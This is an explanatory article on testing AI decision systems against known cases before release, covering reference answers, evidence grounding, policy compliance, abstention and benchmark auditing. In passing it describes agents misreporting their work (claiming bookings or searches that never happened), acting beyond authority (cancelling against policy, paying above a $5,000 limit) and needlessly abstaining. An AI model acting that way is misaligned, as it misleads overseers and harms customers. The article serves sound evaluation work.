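# Testing an AI decision system on known cases before release: accuracy, evidence, policy compliance, abstention and human correction

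## What is being tested, and why one score is not enough

An AI decision system is software that reads a case file, decides what should happen and often carries out the decision. It might settle an insurance claim, refund an order, propose a diagnosis or take down a post. Many now run on a large language model, which looks up documents and acts through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as to search an archive or make a payment.

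Before an AI decision system handles real cases, its owner can test it on known cases, which engineers call offline evaluation. A known case is a past, expert-written or simulated case whose right handling someone has settled before the run. That handling, or the set of acceptable handlings, is the reference answer. The system works through the cases without real effects. It sends no letters, and it records payments only in a copy of the database. A grader then scores the output against the reference answer. The grader may be a rule, a program, a person or a second language model, called a model judge.

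Grading the output includes checking what the system did as well as what it wrote. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from the end state, which is the condition of the database afterwards. For example, a booking agent can write that it has booked a flight even though the database holds no reservation.

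Live monitoring tracks the system on real cases after release. It can reveal situations that nobody thought to test, but errors reach customers before anyone sees them, and there is usually no reference answer to grade against. A live trial splits real cases between a new system and an old one and compares the results. Anthropic estimates that this takes days or weeks.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery service Keeta tests a new version of its customer-service model before release. The new version first handles simulated cases, and a separate inspection checks the resulting records for faults. Only a version that scores at least as well as its predecessor goes on to a live comparison, and a person then approves or refuses the release.

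### Good decisions and good luck

An insurer knows which of its old claims went to court and which closed quietly, but these outcomes don't reliably show how the claims should have been handled. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of a system that must send a claim to either ordinary handling or specialist review without knowing whether the claimant will sue or an injury will get worse. A claim that looked routine in every document may deteriorate for reasons nobody could have foreseen, while another that plainly needed a specialist may settle without trouble in the ordinary queue. Labels based on these outcomes would mark the sound decision on the first claim as wrong and the careless decision on the second as right.

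People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they try. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked twenty students to rate a set of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if only survivors gain the extra years, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years, against 10 without it. That average doesn't depend on whether this particular man survives. The students still rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

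Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It was still 0.64 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

People who write reference answers from closed claims are in the same position as those participants, and telling them to ignore the outcome probably won't help much. It is safer to hide the outcome and give them the file as it stood on the day of the decision.

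Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept a bad result as fair evidence when the person judging does not know what the decision maker knew. They also accept that a series of similar cases can correct a wrong estimate of the odds. For example, if a third of the claims that look routine end in court, it was a mistake to class them as routine. For a single case in an offline test, the tester can avoid missing information by saving exactly what the system was given.

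### What a single score leaves out

Even when the reference answers are good, agreement with them is only one property of a decision. According to *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), the insurer AIG reported that an early rollout of AI agents in underwriting raised data accuracy from 75% to over 90%. That large gain doesn't show whether the agents stayed within their authority or what they did when a file was incomplete.

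A system can score very well on one property and very badly on another. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested thirteen methods on 600 policy tasks, each with a reference decision of not allowed, conditional or needs review. Plain keyword search got a perfect citation score because every passage it cited was one it had retrieved. But it reached the right decision in only 28.5% of tasks, the lowest share of the thirteen methods. A program that answered "needs review" every time would have been right in 45%.

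Averaging the scores does not solve this problem. The same researchers combined their scores into one index and tried 286 sets of weights. Keyword search, their least accurate method, ranked first under about a third of them.

Completion rates can be just as misleading. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. A model judge flagged violations, such as a forbidden action or an invented price, in 27% to 78% of those successes, depending on which model was tested. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and confirmed about 94% of them. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem with their own product. After its first round of training, their model completed substantially more simulated cases than the untuned version but also produced more confirmed failures.

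A test therefore needs separate answers to five questions:

1. Did the system put the case in the right state, meaning the category where it belongs on the evidence available, such as "covered" or "not covered"?
2. Do its material claims, the statements without which the decision would not stand, trace to evidence it retrieved?
3. Did the written policy permit the action, in that case, by that actor, at that point?
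4. Did the system abstain when the file was insufficient, and only then? To abstain is to ask for more information or pass the case to a person.
5. What did human reviewers change in the decision, the reasons or the action?

The fourth question is easy to leave out because a system that finishes its tasks looks competent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores the choice between acting and abstaining separately from task success. It uses the term "competence without restraint" for agents that act well but don't abstain when they should.

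### The decision record

The final verdict alone can't answer all five questions, so the tester has to save a decision record for each case: the inputs as they stood at the time, the evidence the system retrieved, the state it assigned, the claims it made, the action it took and the resulting end state, any abstention, and the reviewer's changes. Each measure compares a different pair of things.

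| Measure | What the grader takes from the record | What the grader compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| State accuracy | Assigned state | Reference answer |
| Evidence grounding | Material claims | Retrieved evidence |
| Policy compliance | Action and end state | Policy in force, applied to the inputs |
| Abstention | Whether the system decided or held back | Whether the inputs were enough for a decision |
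| Human correction | Decision, reasons and action | The reviewer's version of each |

Cao and colleagues use the same principle in their checks. They compare what the agent told the customer with what the tools returned, and check both the agent's statements and its actions against the policy text. They also compare what the agent said it had done with what it did. If either item in a comparison is missing, the check is impossible, and a grader may not notice.

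In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent reported that a colleague had created no page in the company wiki on a given date. It had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong. Two model judges scored the response 0.90 and 0.85. They received only the question and the answer, not the list of documents it had fetched, so they could not tell whether the agent had really searched or only said it had.

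Actions need to be checked with the same care. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation when the policy required it to refuse. The conversation ended politely, and a model judge that read it passed the agent. A small program failed the agent because the task called for no change to the database and a change had occurred.

Missing entries can be ambiguous. If a payment needed a manager's approval and the record contains none, either the manager never approved it or the approval was never saved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats a missing approval as proof of a violation only if the record that should hold it is complete for the period. Without a required record, the verdict should be "undecidable", however much else the log contains.

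A log can't show by itself that it is complete, either. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, imagines a $450 refund whose entry disappears in a database crash. The entries form a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so alterations can be detected. But a chain that has lost its newest entries still passes verification. Shaw detected such losses by comparing the log with a separate list of requests, and a tester can likewise compare the records with the list of cases sent in. In the same experiments, the log contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, which is a reason to save the end state as well as the decision.

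*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes logging every human edit with the reviewer's name, the rationale, and the versions of the model and prompt. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that recorded the model's output, the rules applied, the links to other systems and the human oversight together. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but Solozobov points out that it doesn't prescribe a data model. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, also includes record-keeping and human oversight in its framework for insurers' use of AI.

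### One claim, five ways to fail

An imaginary insurer takes 400 past water-damage claims and determines how each should be handled. Of these, 200 are covered, 120 are not covered, and 80 have too little information on file to decide. The insurer runs its new system on all 400, and a claims handler reviews each output as if it were about to be sent out. The system decides 340 claims and abstains on 60. These totals are not enough to tell whether the 60 abstentions were among the 80 claims with too little information.

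In one of the covered claims, a washing-machine hose burst and flooded a kitchen, and the householder wants $6,400. The insurance covers sudden escapes of water but not the cost of replacing worn parts. The file contains the householder's account, photographs, a repair estimate and a plumber's report, which describes a worn hose that burst. The insurer's rules let the system send a provisional decision by letter, whether it accepts or rejects the claim, but only a manager may release more than $5,000. The system should find the claim covered based on the plumber's report, send the letter and leave the payment to a manager. If it does so and the reviewer changes nothing, the claim is a clean pass, meaning that it is correct on every measure that applies to it. The share of clean passes in a test can be well below each of the five scores.

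Now suppose the system gets the state wrong. It accurately quotes the plumber's remark about wear and the exclusion for worn parts, and concludes that the claim is not covered. But the exclusion applies to the hose, not the flooded floor. Every statement the system relied on traces to a document, the rules allow the letter, and the file contained enough information to decide the claim. A hurried reviewer then signs the letter.

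The system may also find the claim covered and write that the plumber confirmed a burst, without having opened the plumber's report. The statement happens to be true, so the reviewer, who has read the report, sees nothing to change. Only comparing the statement with the retrieved evidence shows that the system had no support for it.

In another version, the finding and the evidence are both sound, but the system breaks the $5,000 limit by paying the $6,400 itself. The householder was owed the money, and the reviewer checks the letter and the sum and finds both correct.

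The system can also be too cautious. It records the claim as covered and cites the report, then passes the case to a person instead of deciding. The rules permit that, and the reviewer agrees with the recorded finding, but the abstention was needless because the file had enough evidence to decide the case.

The remaining failure shows up only in the reviewer's changes. The state, the evidence, the action and the choice to decide rather than abstain are all correct, but the letter quotes a clause number and gives the claimant no explanation, so the reviewer rewrites it. None of the other four measures covers whether a claimant can understand the letter. The rewrite counts as a correction, but only a further check can establish whether it improved the letter.

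The more dangerous mistake about abstention is to decide a claim without enough evidence. If the plumber's report is missing and nothing else in the file distinguishes a burst from a slow leak, the system should ask for the report. If it answers "covered" instead, the decision is premature. The system may still cite the remaining documents accurately and send a letter that the rules allow, and the reviewer may miss the mistake. If the report arrives a week later and describes a burst hose, the answer will have been right only by luck.

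## Building the set of known cases and their reference answers

To test its system, the insurer needs to know the correct way to handle each of its 400 claims. If a reference answer is wrong, the test will mark correct handling as wrong and the same mistake as correct, and the final score won't show that this happened.

### Where cases and answers come from

Past files are the most realistic cases, with the vague letters and contradictory accounts that the system will encounter in use. But most of them cover common situations, and they contain traces of the original decisions. Expert-written cases can target rules that seldom apply, and the experts know exactly which facts matter, but these cases tend to be neater than real ones. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance with help from Colorado's labor department,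 which gave them its internal guide for officials. Simulated environments let the system ask questions, take actions and get responses.

The easiest reference answer to obtain is the historical decision. Scoring the system against it measures how often the system agrees with past staff, including when they were wrong, and the policy may have changed since. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of recovery after cardiac arrest, warns that models trained on such records can copy doctors' errors and create self-fulfilling prophecies.

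Experts can instead judge each file under the current policy, without seeing the old decision or the outcome. This costs more, and experts disagree with one another. It may also not work for some decisions. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports that its authors could not credibly produce a list of correct choices under realistic experimental conditions.

A program that applies the rules is consistent and can produce reference answers for thousands of cases, but it only suits rules that leave no room for judgment. One bug can also make many answers wrong. An insurer might use a program to calculate the sum due and have two handlers decide independently whether the claim is covered, with a senior colleague settling disagreements. If the policy allows a case to be handled in several ways, the reference answer has to include all of them.

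### A simulated example: τ²-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in simulations of a shop, an airline and a phone company. The airline agent gets a written policy and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It has six read tools for looking things up and six write tools for changing the database, for example by cancelling a booking. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants. When the conversation ends, a program compares the end state of the database with a reference end state. The test can also check whether the agent gave the customer required information.

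In the phone company's tasks, the simulated customer has tools as well, which read and change the settings of a mock phone. A program assembles these tasks from small faults, each defined by three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for instance by switching on airplane mode.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it.
- Assertion functions test the result, such as whether the phone has service.

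Combining the faults gives 2,285 possible tasks, of which the researchers selected 114. For each task, the program confirms that the state passes every assertion after the whole solution has run, and that it doesn't pass them all before then. Without the second check, an agent might get credit for doing only part of the work, or none.

The simulated customer is the weak point. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, human annotators found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations. In 13% of conversations, the error made the task impossible, so the agent could fail through no fault of its own. In the phone company conversations, the customer made errors in 16% and made the task impossible in 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and see.

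### The replay rule

When a test case comes from a past file, the tester should show the system only what someone could have known on the date of the decision, and remove the opinions of officials who handled the case earlier. In the washing-machine claim, the tester can keep the plumber's view of the hose because it is evidence, but must remove a handler's note reading "sudden escape, pay" because it reveals the answer.

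Late information can be hard to spot. Hospital diagnosis codes look like ordinary admission data, but staff finalize them after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a model that predicts hospital deaths and is given a code for brain death. Similarly, according to *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), many studies predict a court ruling from text that the judge wrote after reaching it. Earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights found that models performed worse with documents from before the judgment, although some of the drop may be because those documents were less complete.

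Search tools and memory can also leak later information into a test. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. Saved, time-stamped copies of web pages are safer. In *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues froze the documents available to a search system but let its memory include later interactions. The later interactions alone raised the share of relevant items it found by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

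If a document's date is uncertain, the tester can give it to the system on the latest plausible day of the replay, so that an error delays the information rather than revealing it too early. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to replay hospital records. Replay can't supply evidence that never existed. If the system asks for a moisture reading that nobody took, the tester can grade the request but can't show what the system would have done with the result.

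### When only some cases have an outcome

Some reference answers depend on outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. A bank learns this only for the loans it granted. When past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, statisticians call it the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank received 1,000 applications, granted 600 and refused 400. A new system would grant 700 loans, 500 to people the bank accepted and 200 to people it refused. Of the 500, 25 defaulted, a rate of 5%. Nobody knows how many of the other 200 would have defaulted, so the system's default rate could be anywhere from 3.6% (25/700) if none did to 32% (225/700) if all did. The observed 5% may well understate it, since the loan officers presumably had reasons for their refusals. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models only on approved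 applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy for all applicants. Training on accepted cases alone is also risky, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example where it can produce a model arbitrarily far from the correct one.

The most cautious remedy is to report the whole range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for cases where the original decision maker may have known things the record omits. *Hidden Tails* (2026) also uses such ranges to identify which missing outcomes are most worth collecting. The bank could, for instance, collect some by granting a few of the disputed loans and seeing whether they are repaid.

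To get a single figure, the tester needs a stronger assumption, such as that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with the same record. This is reasonable only if the officers saw nothing relevant beyond the record and every type of applicant had some chance of a loan. If the 200 refused applicants would default at 5%, they add 10 defaults and the system's rate stays at 5%. But if the officers refused them because of worrying interviews, and 40% would default, they add 80 defaults and the rate rises to 15%.

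Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced another method in 2017, which uses differences in leniency between decision makers. An officer who grants 90% of applications leaves few outcomes unknown, so that officer's cases can serve to test stricter policies. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict officers receive similar applicants, for example because the bank assigns applications at random. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses medical experts' estimates for patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes because the estimates may be wrong.

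The insurer avoids most of this problem by having experts judge the claims, since they can assess a refused claim as easily as a paid one. But if it relies on appeals to find its past mistakes, it tends to find only claims it wrongly refused, because people it wrongly paid have no reason to appeal.

### Making an insufficient file

The set also needs cases where the right response is to abstain, some of which arise naturally. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) used official investigations of accidents and vehicle defects, many of which ended with the cause undetermined. But the source of a case largely predicted the answer, because most American aviation and vehicle-defect cases stayed open, while most cases from four other safety boards ended with a cause. A rule based only on the source reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates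 on cases that should close and cases that should stay open, so guessing scores 50. Bi and colleagues therefore also compared cases within each source, where the rule scores exactly 50.

The tester can also remove the decisive document from a complete file. In the washing-machine claim, that is the plumber's report. The steps are:

1. Ask the expert who settled the case which document the answer depends on, and remove it.
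2. Search the rest of the file for the same fact. The repair estimate might mention a burst hose. Bi and colleagues found possible repetition of this kind in 42 of 62 cases.
3. Ask an expert who hasn't seen the full file whether the remaining documents are enough for a decision.
4. Make a control version by removing the same number of unimportant documents, such as the photographs. The claim should still be decidable. A system that abstains on both versions may simply be reacting to a thinner file.

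The length of a file can strongly indicate whether it contains sufficient evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) measured how well simple clues could pick out the sufficient file from a pair, where chance is 0.5. On one existing dataset, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. Replacing the decisive passage with a related but unhelpful one keeps the number of passages constant, but the replacement may have less in common with the question. In one set built this way, a measure of shared words scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both files reduced that score to 0.510, but a classifier that never saw the question still scored 0.743.

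The insurer could replace the plumber's report with an invoice that gives the date and price of the visit but not the cause of the leak. It should then check whether a simple rule based on file length or document type can still identify the claims with insufficient evidence.

A file that lacks only one fact makes a harder test than one that lacks several, because it looks more like a complete file. Afane and colleagues made 56% of their questions undecidable by withholding one to four critical facts. They caution that real gaps are messier, with ambiguous information and conflicting accounts. Constructed cases should supplement naturally incomplete files, not replace them.

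### Rare cases that cost a lot

A random sample contains few of the cases where mistakes are most expensive. If 2% of an insurer's claims exceed $50,000, a sample of 300 will include about six of them, too few to show how the system handles large claims. The tester can draw 200 ordinary claims and 100 large ones instead.

Suppose the system gets 10 of the 200 ordinary claims wrong (5%) and 20 of the 100 large ones (20%). The raw error rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%, but large claims make up a third of this test and only 2% of the insurer's work. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the insurer's work gives 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 5.3%. The insurer should also report the 20% rate for large claims, because the average doesn't show it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues use similar weights to turn doctors' ratings of a sample into rates for the full set.

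Weighting works only if the tester knows each group's real share of cases and picks cases at random within each group. Cases chosen because they looked difficult are good for finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, even with weighting.

### What an audit of nine benchmarks found

Published test sets contain serious mistakes too. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which systems apply written rules to cases. They traced answers back to the rules, ran the reference programs and gave the graders specially constructed answers. For some faults, they also graded the same responses from three models before and after correcting the benchmark, so any change in score came only from the correction.

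In RuleArena Tax, a program calculates the reference answers. One taxpayer owes $7,102 before credits of $8,192. The form requires a negative result to be entered as zero, but the program carried −$1,090 forward. Other taxes minus payments come to $703, so the taxpayer owes $703. The program instead calculated a refund of $387, and a model that followed the form was marked wrong. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Each model gained between 15 and 25 accepted answers, and the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B shrank from 14 cases to four.

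Grading errors had a much larger effect on the tax questions of LegalBench SARA. The grader deleted decimal points before reading a number, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713 and failed against a reference answer of $259,487. It also rejected correct answers of 0. It accepted a number *p* for a reference answer *r* only if |*p*/(*r* + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1, and the left side equals 1 when both numbers are 0. Correcting both faults raised the number of accepted answers for each of the three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Each model gained more than 80 percentage points without a change to any response, and the models' ranking changed.

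Some graders were too lenient. The grader for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, skipped any question without a recorded prediction. Counting Gemma's 53 missing predictions as failures lowered its score from 58% to 47%. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, an agent has to tell managers what equipment costs and whether their budget covers it. The grader gave full credit to replies with the right cost but the wrong answer about the budget. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allowed at most one hour between requests, but its grader accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.

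A correct total can also hide faulty steps. A reference program in DeonticBench counted one dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, but still produced the correct $4,000 exemption. OpenExempt, a benchmark on protecting property from creditors, gave models faulty intermediate amounts as if they were solved steps. When Xiao and Cai tested Haiku on an adapted version of 69 cases, it got 50 right with the published amounts, 68 with corrected amounts and all 69 with no intermediate amounts.

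Other reference answers were not adequately supported by the input the model received. One LegalBench question depended on a schedule of tax rates that was missing from the input. In ShARC, two identical inputs had different reference answers, one "No" and the other a request for clarification. PolicyGuardBench contained 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting verdicts. Even in its stricter test set, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input will fail to match at least 61 labels.

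Xiao and Cai selected the benchmarks deliberately and relied partly on language models, without domain experts, to read the cases. Their counts therefore don't provide an error rate for benchmarks in general. But the individual faults are easy to verify, and the obvious check of rerunning the reference program would have missed several of them, because it only reproduces the program's mistakes.

Model judges can help look for such faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) uses them to check whether the expected behavior fits the policy, and how many policy rules have a test case with a request that would break the rule. In the airline tasks of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, only 31% or 46% of the rules passed the paper's coverage threshold, depending on the judge. The judges' scores correlated moderately to strongly, but not perfectly, with a human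 annotator's, so a person should confirm the problems the judges find.

These failures suggest a checklist for the insurer's own set:

1. Give an expert only the policy and file that the system will see, and ask whether they support the reference answer.
2. Search for identical inputs with different reference answers.
3. Remove later information and earlier officials' opinions.
4. Recalculate some answers by hand, including the intermediate steps.
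5. Test the grader with correct answers in several formats, including zero, and with answers that are partly right, reversed, duplicated or empty.
6. Confirm that every case counts in the total, including those where the system returned nothing usable.
7. Try to predict the reference answers from the source or length of the file alone.
8. List the policy's rules and count the cases that test each one.

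### Keeping the set usable

A set of cases with correct answers loses its value if the system has already seen those answers, a problem known as contamination. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model asked to predict the result of a 2018 appeal over disability benefits. Its prediction was correct and completely certain, but all five claims in its reasoning described the court's actual decision. Contamination can also come from a system's instructions. Princeton University removed results from *TAU-bench Airline*, its public ranking of agents, because one agent's file of worked examples contained test cases.

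An insurer's private files are less likely to appear in a model's training data. But if its engineers keep adjusting the system after each test, they will gradually fit it to the claims they test on. The insurer should hold back some cases until the release test and keep related claims, such as those from a single flooded apartment block, in the same set. Bi and colleagues did not split any incident between their development and test sets. However, they chose the final version of one model using a set that included 22 of their 64 main test cases, so they also reported results without those 22.

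The insurer should record each score with the versions of the cases, reference answers, policy and grader used to produce it. If it corrects only a reference answer or the grader, it can rescore the saved responses, but if it adds a missing document or changes the question, it has to run the system again because the input has changed.

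## Cases where more than one decision is defensible

Checking can remove wrong reference answers, but some cases have no single right answer. A written policy may not cover a situation, may use words that people interpret differently, or may contain rules that contradict each other. The reference answer is then a set of acceptable decisions, and the system passes if it chooses any of them.

The insurer's rules let only a manager release more than $5,000, but they don't specify whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole claim. For the $6,400 washing-machine claim, the system could pay $4,000 for the floor and $2,400 for the cabinets, keeping each payment under the limit. One handler may accept this, and another may see it as a way around the rule. No extra document from the householder would settle the question, because the gap is in the policy.

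*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as ambiguous when plausible interpretations of the policy support at least two different outcomes. Its 40 tasks are built from Amazon's return policy, which requires most products to be in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. Two annotators listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks, and their lists differed substantially, so people may not agree on which outcomes are plausible.

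Some policies are written to allow more than one decision. Xiao and Cai describe 200 cases of suspected traffic spoofing in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of company procedures. For medium-risk cases, suspension is the default, but an investigator may choose a warning instead. The stored answer is a warning in 39 cases. A system that always followed the default would be marked wrong on all 39 and score at most 80.5%, although the policy permits suspension in each of them.

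### A wrong answer or one valid reading

A test can mark a defensible response wrong for two reasons. The reference answer may contradict the policy on any reading, as in the tax example where a program ignored an instruction to enter zero, and someone then has to correct that answer. Or the reference answer may be one valid reading of an unclear policy. Replacing it with another reading would only penalize different systems, so the owner has to clarify the policy or accept both answers.

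Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, made this distinction in a September audit of τ²-bench's airline and shop policies. Before looking at any results, Cao used AI tools to help check whether each clause covered the situation, addressed boundary cases, combined clearly with other clauses, or depended on unstated assumptions. Cao then examined failed runs and counted a task as affected only if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear, and a competent person could have made the same decision.

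The audit found 17 gaps, 15 of them in the airline policy, and sorted them into five kinds:

| Kind of gap | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't cover the situation | 4 | Passengers can't modify a basic economy flight. Can they cancel it and book another? |
| A rule omits a boundary case | 6 | A passenger with a delayed flight can get compensation after changing or cancelling. What if the passenger wants to do neither? |
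| Two clear rules conflict | 0 | The only candidate had a reference answer that no reading supported. |
| A rule relies on something undefined | 4 | Passengers can cancel within 24 hours of booking. Does exactly 24 hours count? |
| Rules are clear separately but not in sequence | 3 | After upgrading a basic economy ticket, can the passenger change the flight? |

Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted every task four times. The gaps affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. The average success rate was 37% on the affected airline tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5's rate fell the most, from 64.5% to 32.1%, while the other two models' rates fell about five points each. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's rate should have fallen the least.

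These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because seven tasks give only 28 runs per model and Cao confirmed gaps only on tasks where at least one run had failed. Selecting tasks this way lowers that group's average by itself. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every failure. On the two tasks about compensation for delays, six of Kimi's eight runs stopped after repeated tool errors.

In one compensation task, the reference answer was a $150 certificate with no change to the booking. GPT-5 treated passengers as eligible only if they change or cancel, so it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. It scored zero because the end state contained a flight change. The maintainers of τ³-bench later reversed the reference answer and decided that the passenger should get no certificate, which means two groups of competent people had read the same clause in opposite ways.

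### Why the shop's tools closed the gaps

The shop's policy has gaps too. For example, an agent may modify an order only once, but the policy is unclear about whether a failed attempt counts. The ambiguity caused no trouble because the software enforces one interpretation. Modifying a "pending" order changes its status, and the tools then reject further changes.

Airline reservations keep their status after a change, so an agent can upgrade a basic economy ticket and then try to use the looser rules for the new class. According to the airline policy, the software also does not check whether a passenger qualifies for cancellation or compensation. Cao counted 18 checks in the airline's tools and 32 in the shop's. But the airline's rules are also more complicated, so comparing the two policies can't separate the effect of complicated rules from that of missing checks.

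A tool can close a loophole in a policy without making the policy clearer. It enforces the programmer's interpretation, which the policy's owner should know. The insurer could block the split payment by making its payment tool add up all payments on a claim, but it should first decide that the limit applies to the total.

### Reddit's defensibility study

Content moderation raises the same problem on a much larger scale. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, audited more than 193,000 decisions that a model had proposed for Reddit posts, none of which took effect. An audit model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received each post, the rules of the site and the community, relevant precedents, and the proposed decision to remove or approve the post. It had to cite a rule and then assign one of three levels:

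- Robustly defensible: an explicit rule directly authorizes the decision.
- Plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- Indefensible: no rule authorizes it, or the reasoning depends on something outside the rules.

The audit model also performed an "inverse check" of whether the rules could support the opposite decision. The study uses these answers to calculate two measures:

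Defensibility Index = (robustly defensible + plausibly defensible decisions) / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

On a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the Defensibility Index was 92.3% and the Ambiguity Index 18.3%. Agreement with human moderators looked much worse, with an F1 score of 45.7%. F1 is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of posts that both the model and the moderators removed, *FP* the number that only the model removed, and *FN* the number that only the moderators removed (false negatives). The audit model judged about 80% of the false negatives defensible. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, conclude that scoring by agreement mostly penalizes the model for following the written rules.

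### How far to trust the defensibility rate

Comparing 45.7% with 92.3% exaggerates the gap, because F1 excludes posts that both the model and the moderators left up, while the Defensibility Index includes them. A second sample, chosen to include many contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. The model and the moderators agreed on 66% of the decisions in that sample (they disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899), and the Defensibility Index was 87.3%. The gap is therefore 21 points, compared with 33 if F1 is used.

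The index also counts "plausibly defensible" as a pass. In a repeat of the audit on the random sample, the inverse check was positive for 22.2% of decisions. It was positive for about 2% of the robustly defensible decisions, 60% of the plausibly defensible ones and 88% of the indefensible ones. Since 7.7% of decisions were indefensible, these figures imply that about 23% were only plausibly defensible and 69% robustly so. An index that counted only robustly defensible decisions would therefore be near 70%. The figures also imply that indefensible decisions make up about 30% of the cases in the Ambiguity Index, and some of these may be errors rather than signs of an unclear policy.

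False negatives are especially easy to defend because a post can stay up unless a rule clearly forbids it.

The largest concern is that all the verdicts come from an audit model. In part of the study, the same Gemini model both made and audited the decisions. An audit model biased toward the moderation model would approve more of its decisions and so raise the Defensibility Index. O'Herlihy and Català get this backwards in one of their four replies to the concern, arguing that such bias would have produced a low index.

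The second reply is a survey in which 121 people rated 30 cases. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the audit results, so the audit model orders cases roughly as people do. But a lenient judge can rank cases well and still pass too many, so the survey doesn't confirm the 92.3% figure.

The third is an experiment with 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit. The audit model judged the same decisions using only the rules' titles, then with short descriptions added, and finally with the full text. The Ambiguity Index fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then 7.4%, which is good evidence that the audit responds to the wording of the rules. The Defensibility Index hardly changed, rising from 97.4% to 98.1%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the pass mark is too low.

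The researchers also found that audit scores were less stable for cases marked ambiguous. The same model produced the ambiguity labels and the scores, so the two aren't independent. The instability is a problem for anyone who relies on a single verdict. When the researchers audited 100 contested cases 1,000 times each, the model called 44 of them indefensible in more than 10% but fewer than 90% of the runs.

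A separate robustness test provides better evidence that the audit doesn't approve everything. The researchers reversed the action in 123 cases, and the audit score combined with a text-matching check caught 115 of them. But they concede that these checks can't distinguish genuine ambiguity from a decision that cites a real rule and stretches its meaning.

O'Herlihy and Català also propose an automation gate, which lets the model act alone only in communities with at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. People review decisions in all other communities. In a simulation of 270 communities, the model handled 78.6% of decisions under the gate, and the share of its decisions that were indefensible fell from 5.66% to 2.72%. This is a 52% reduction, although O'Herlihy and Català report 64.9%.

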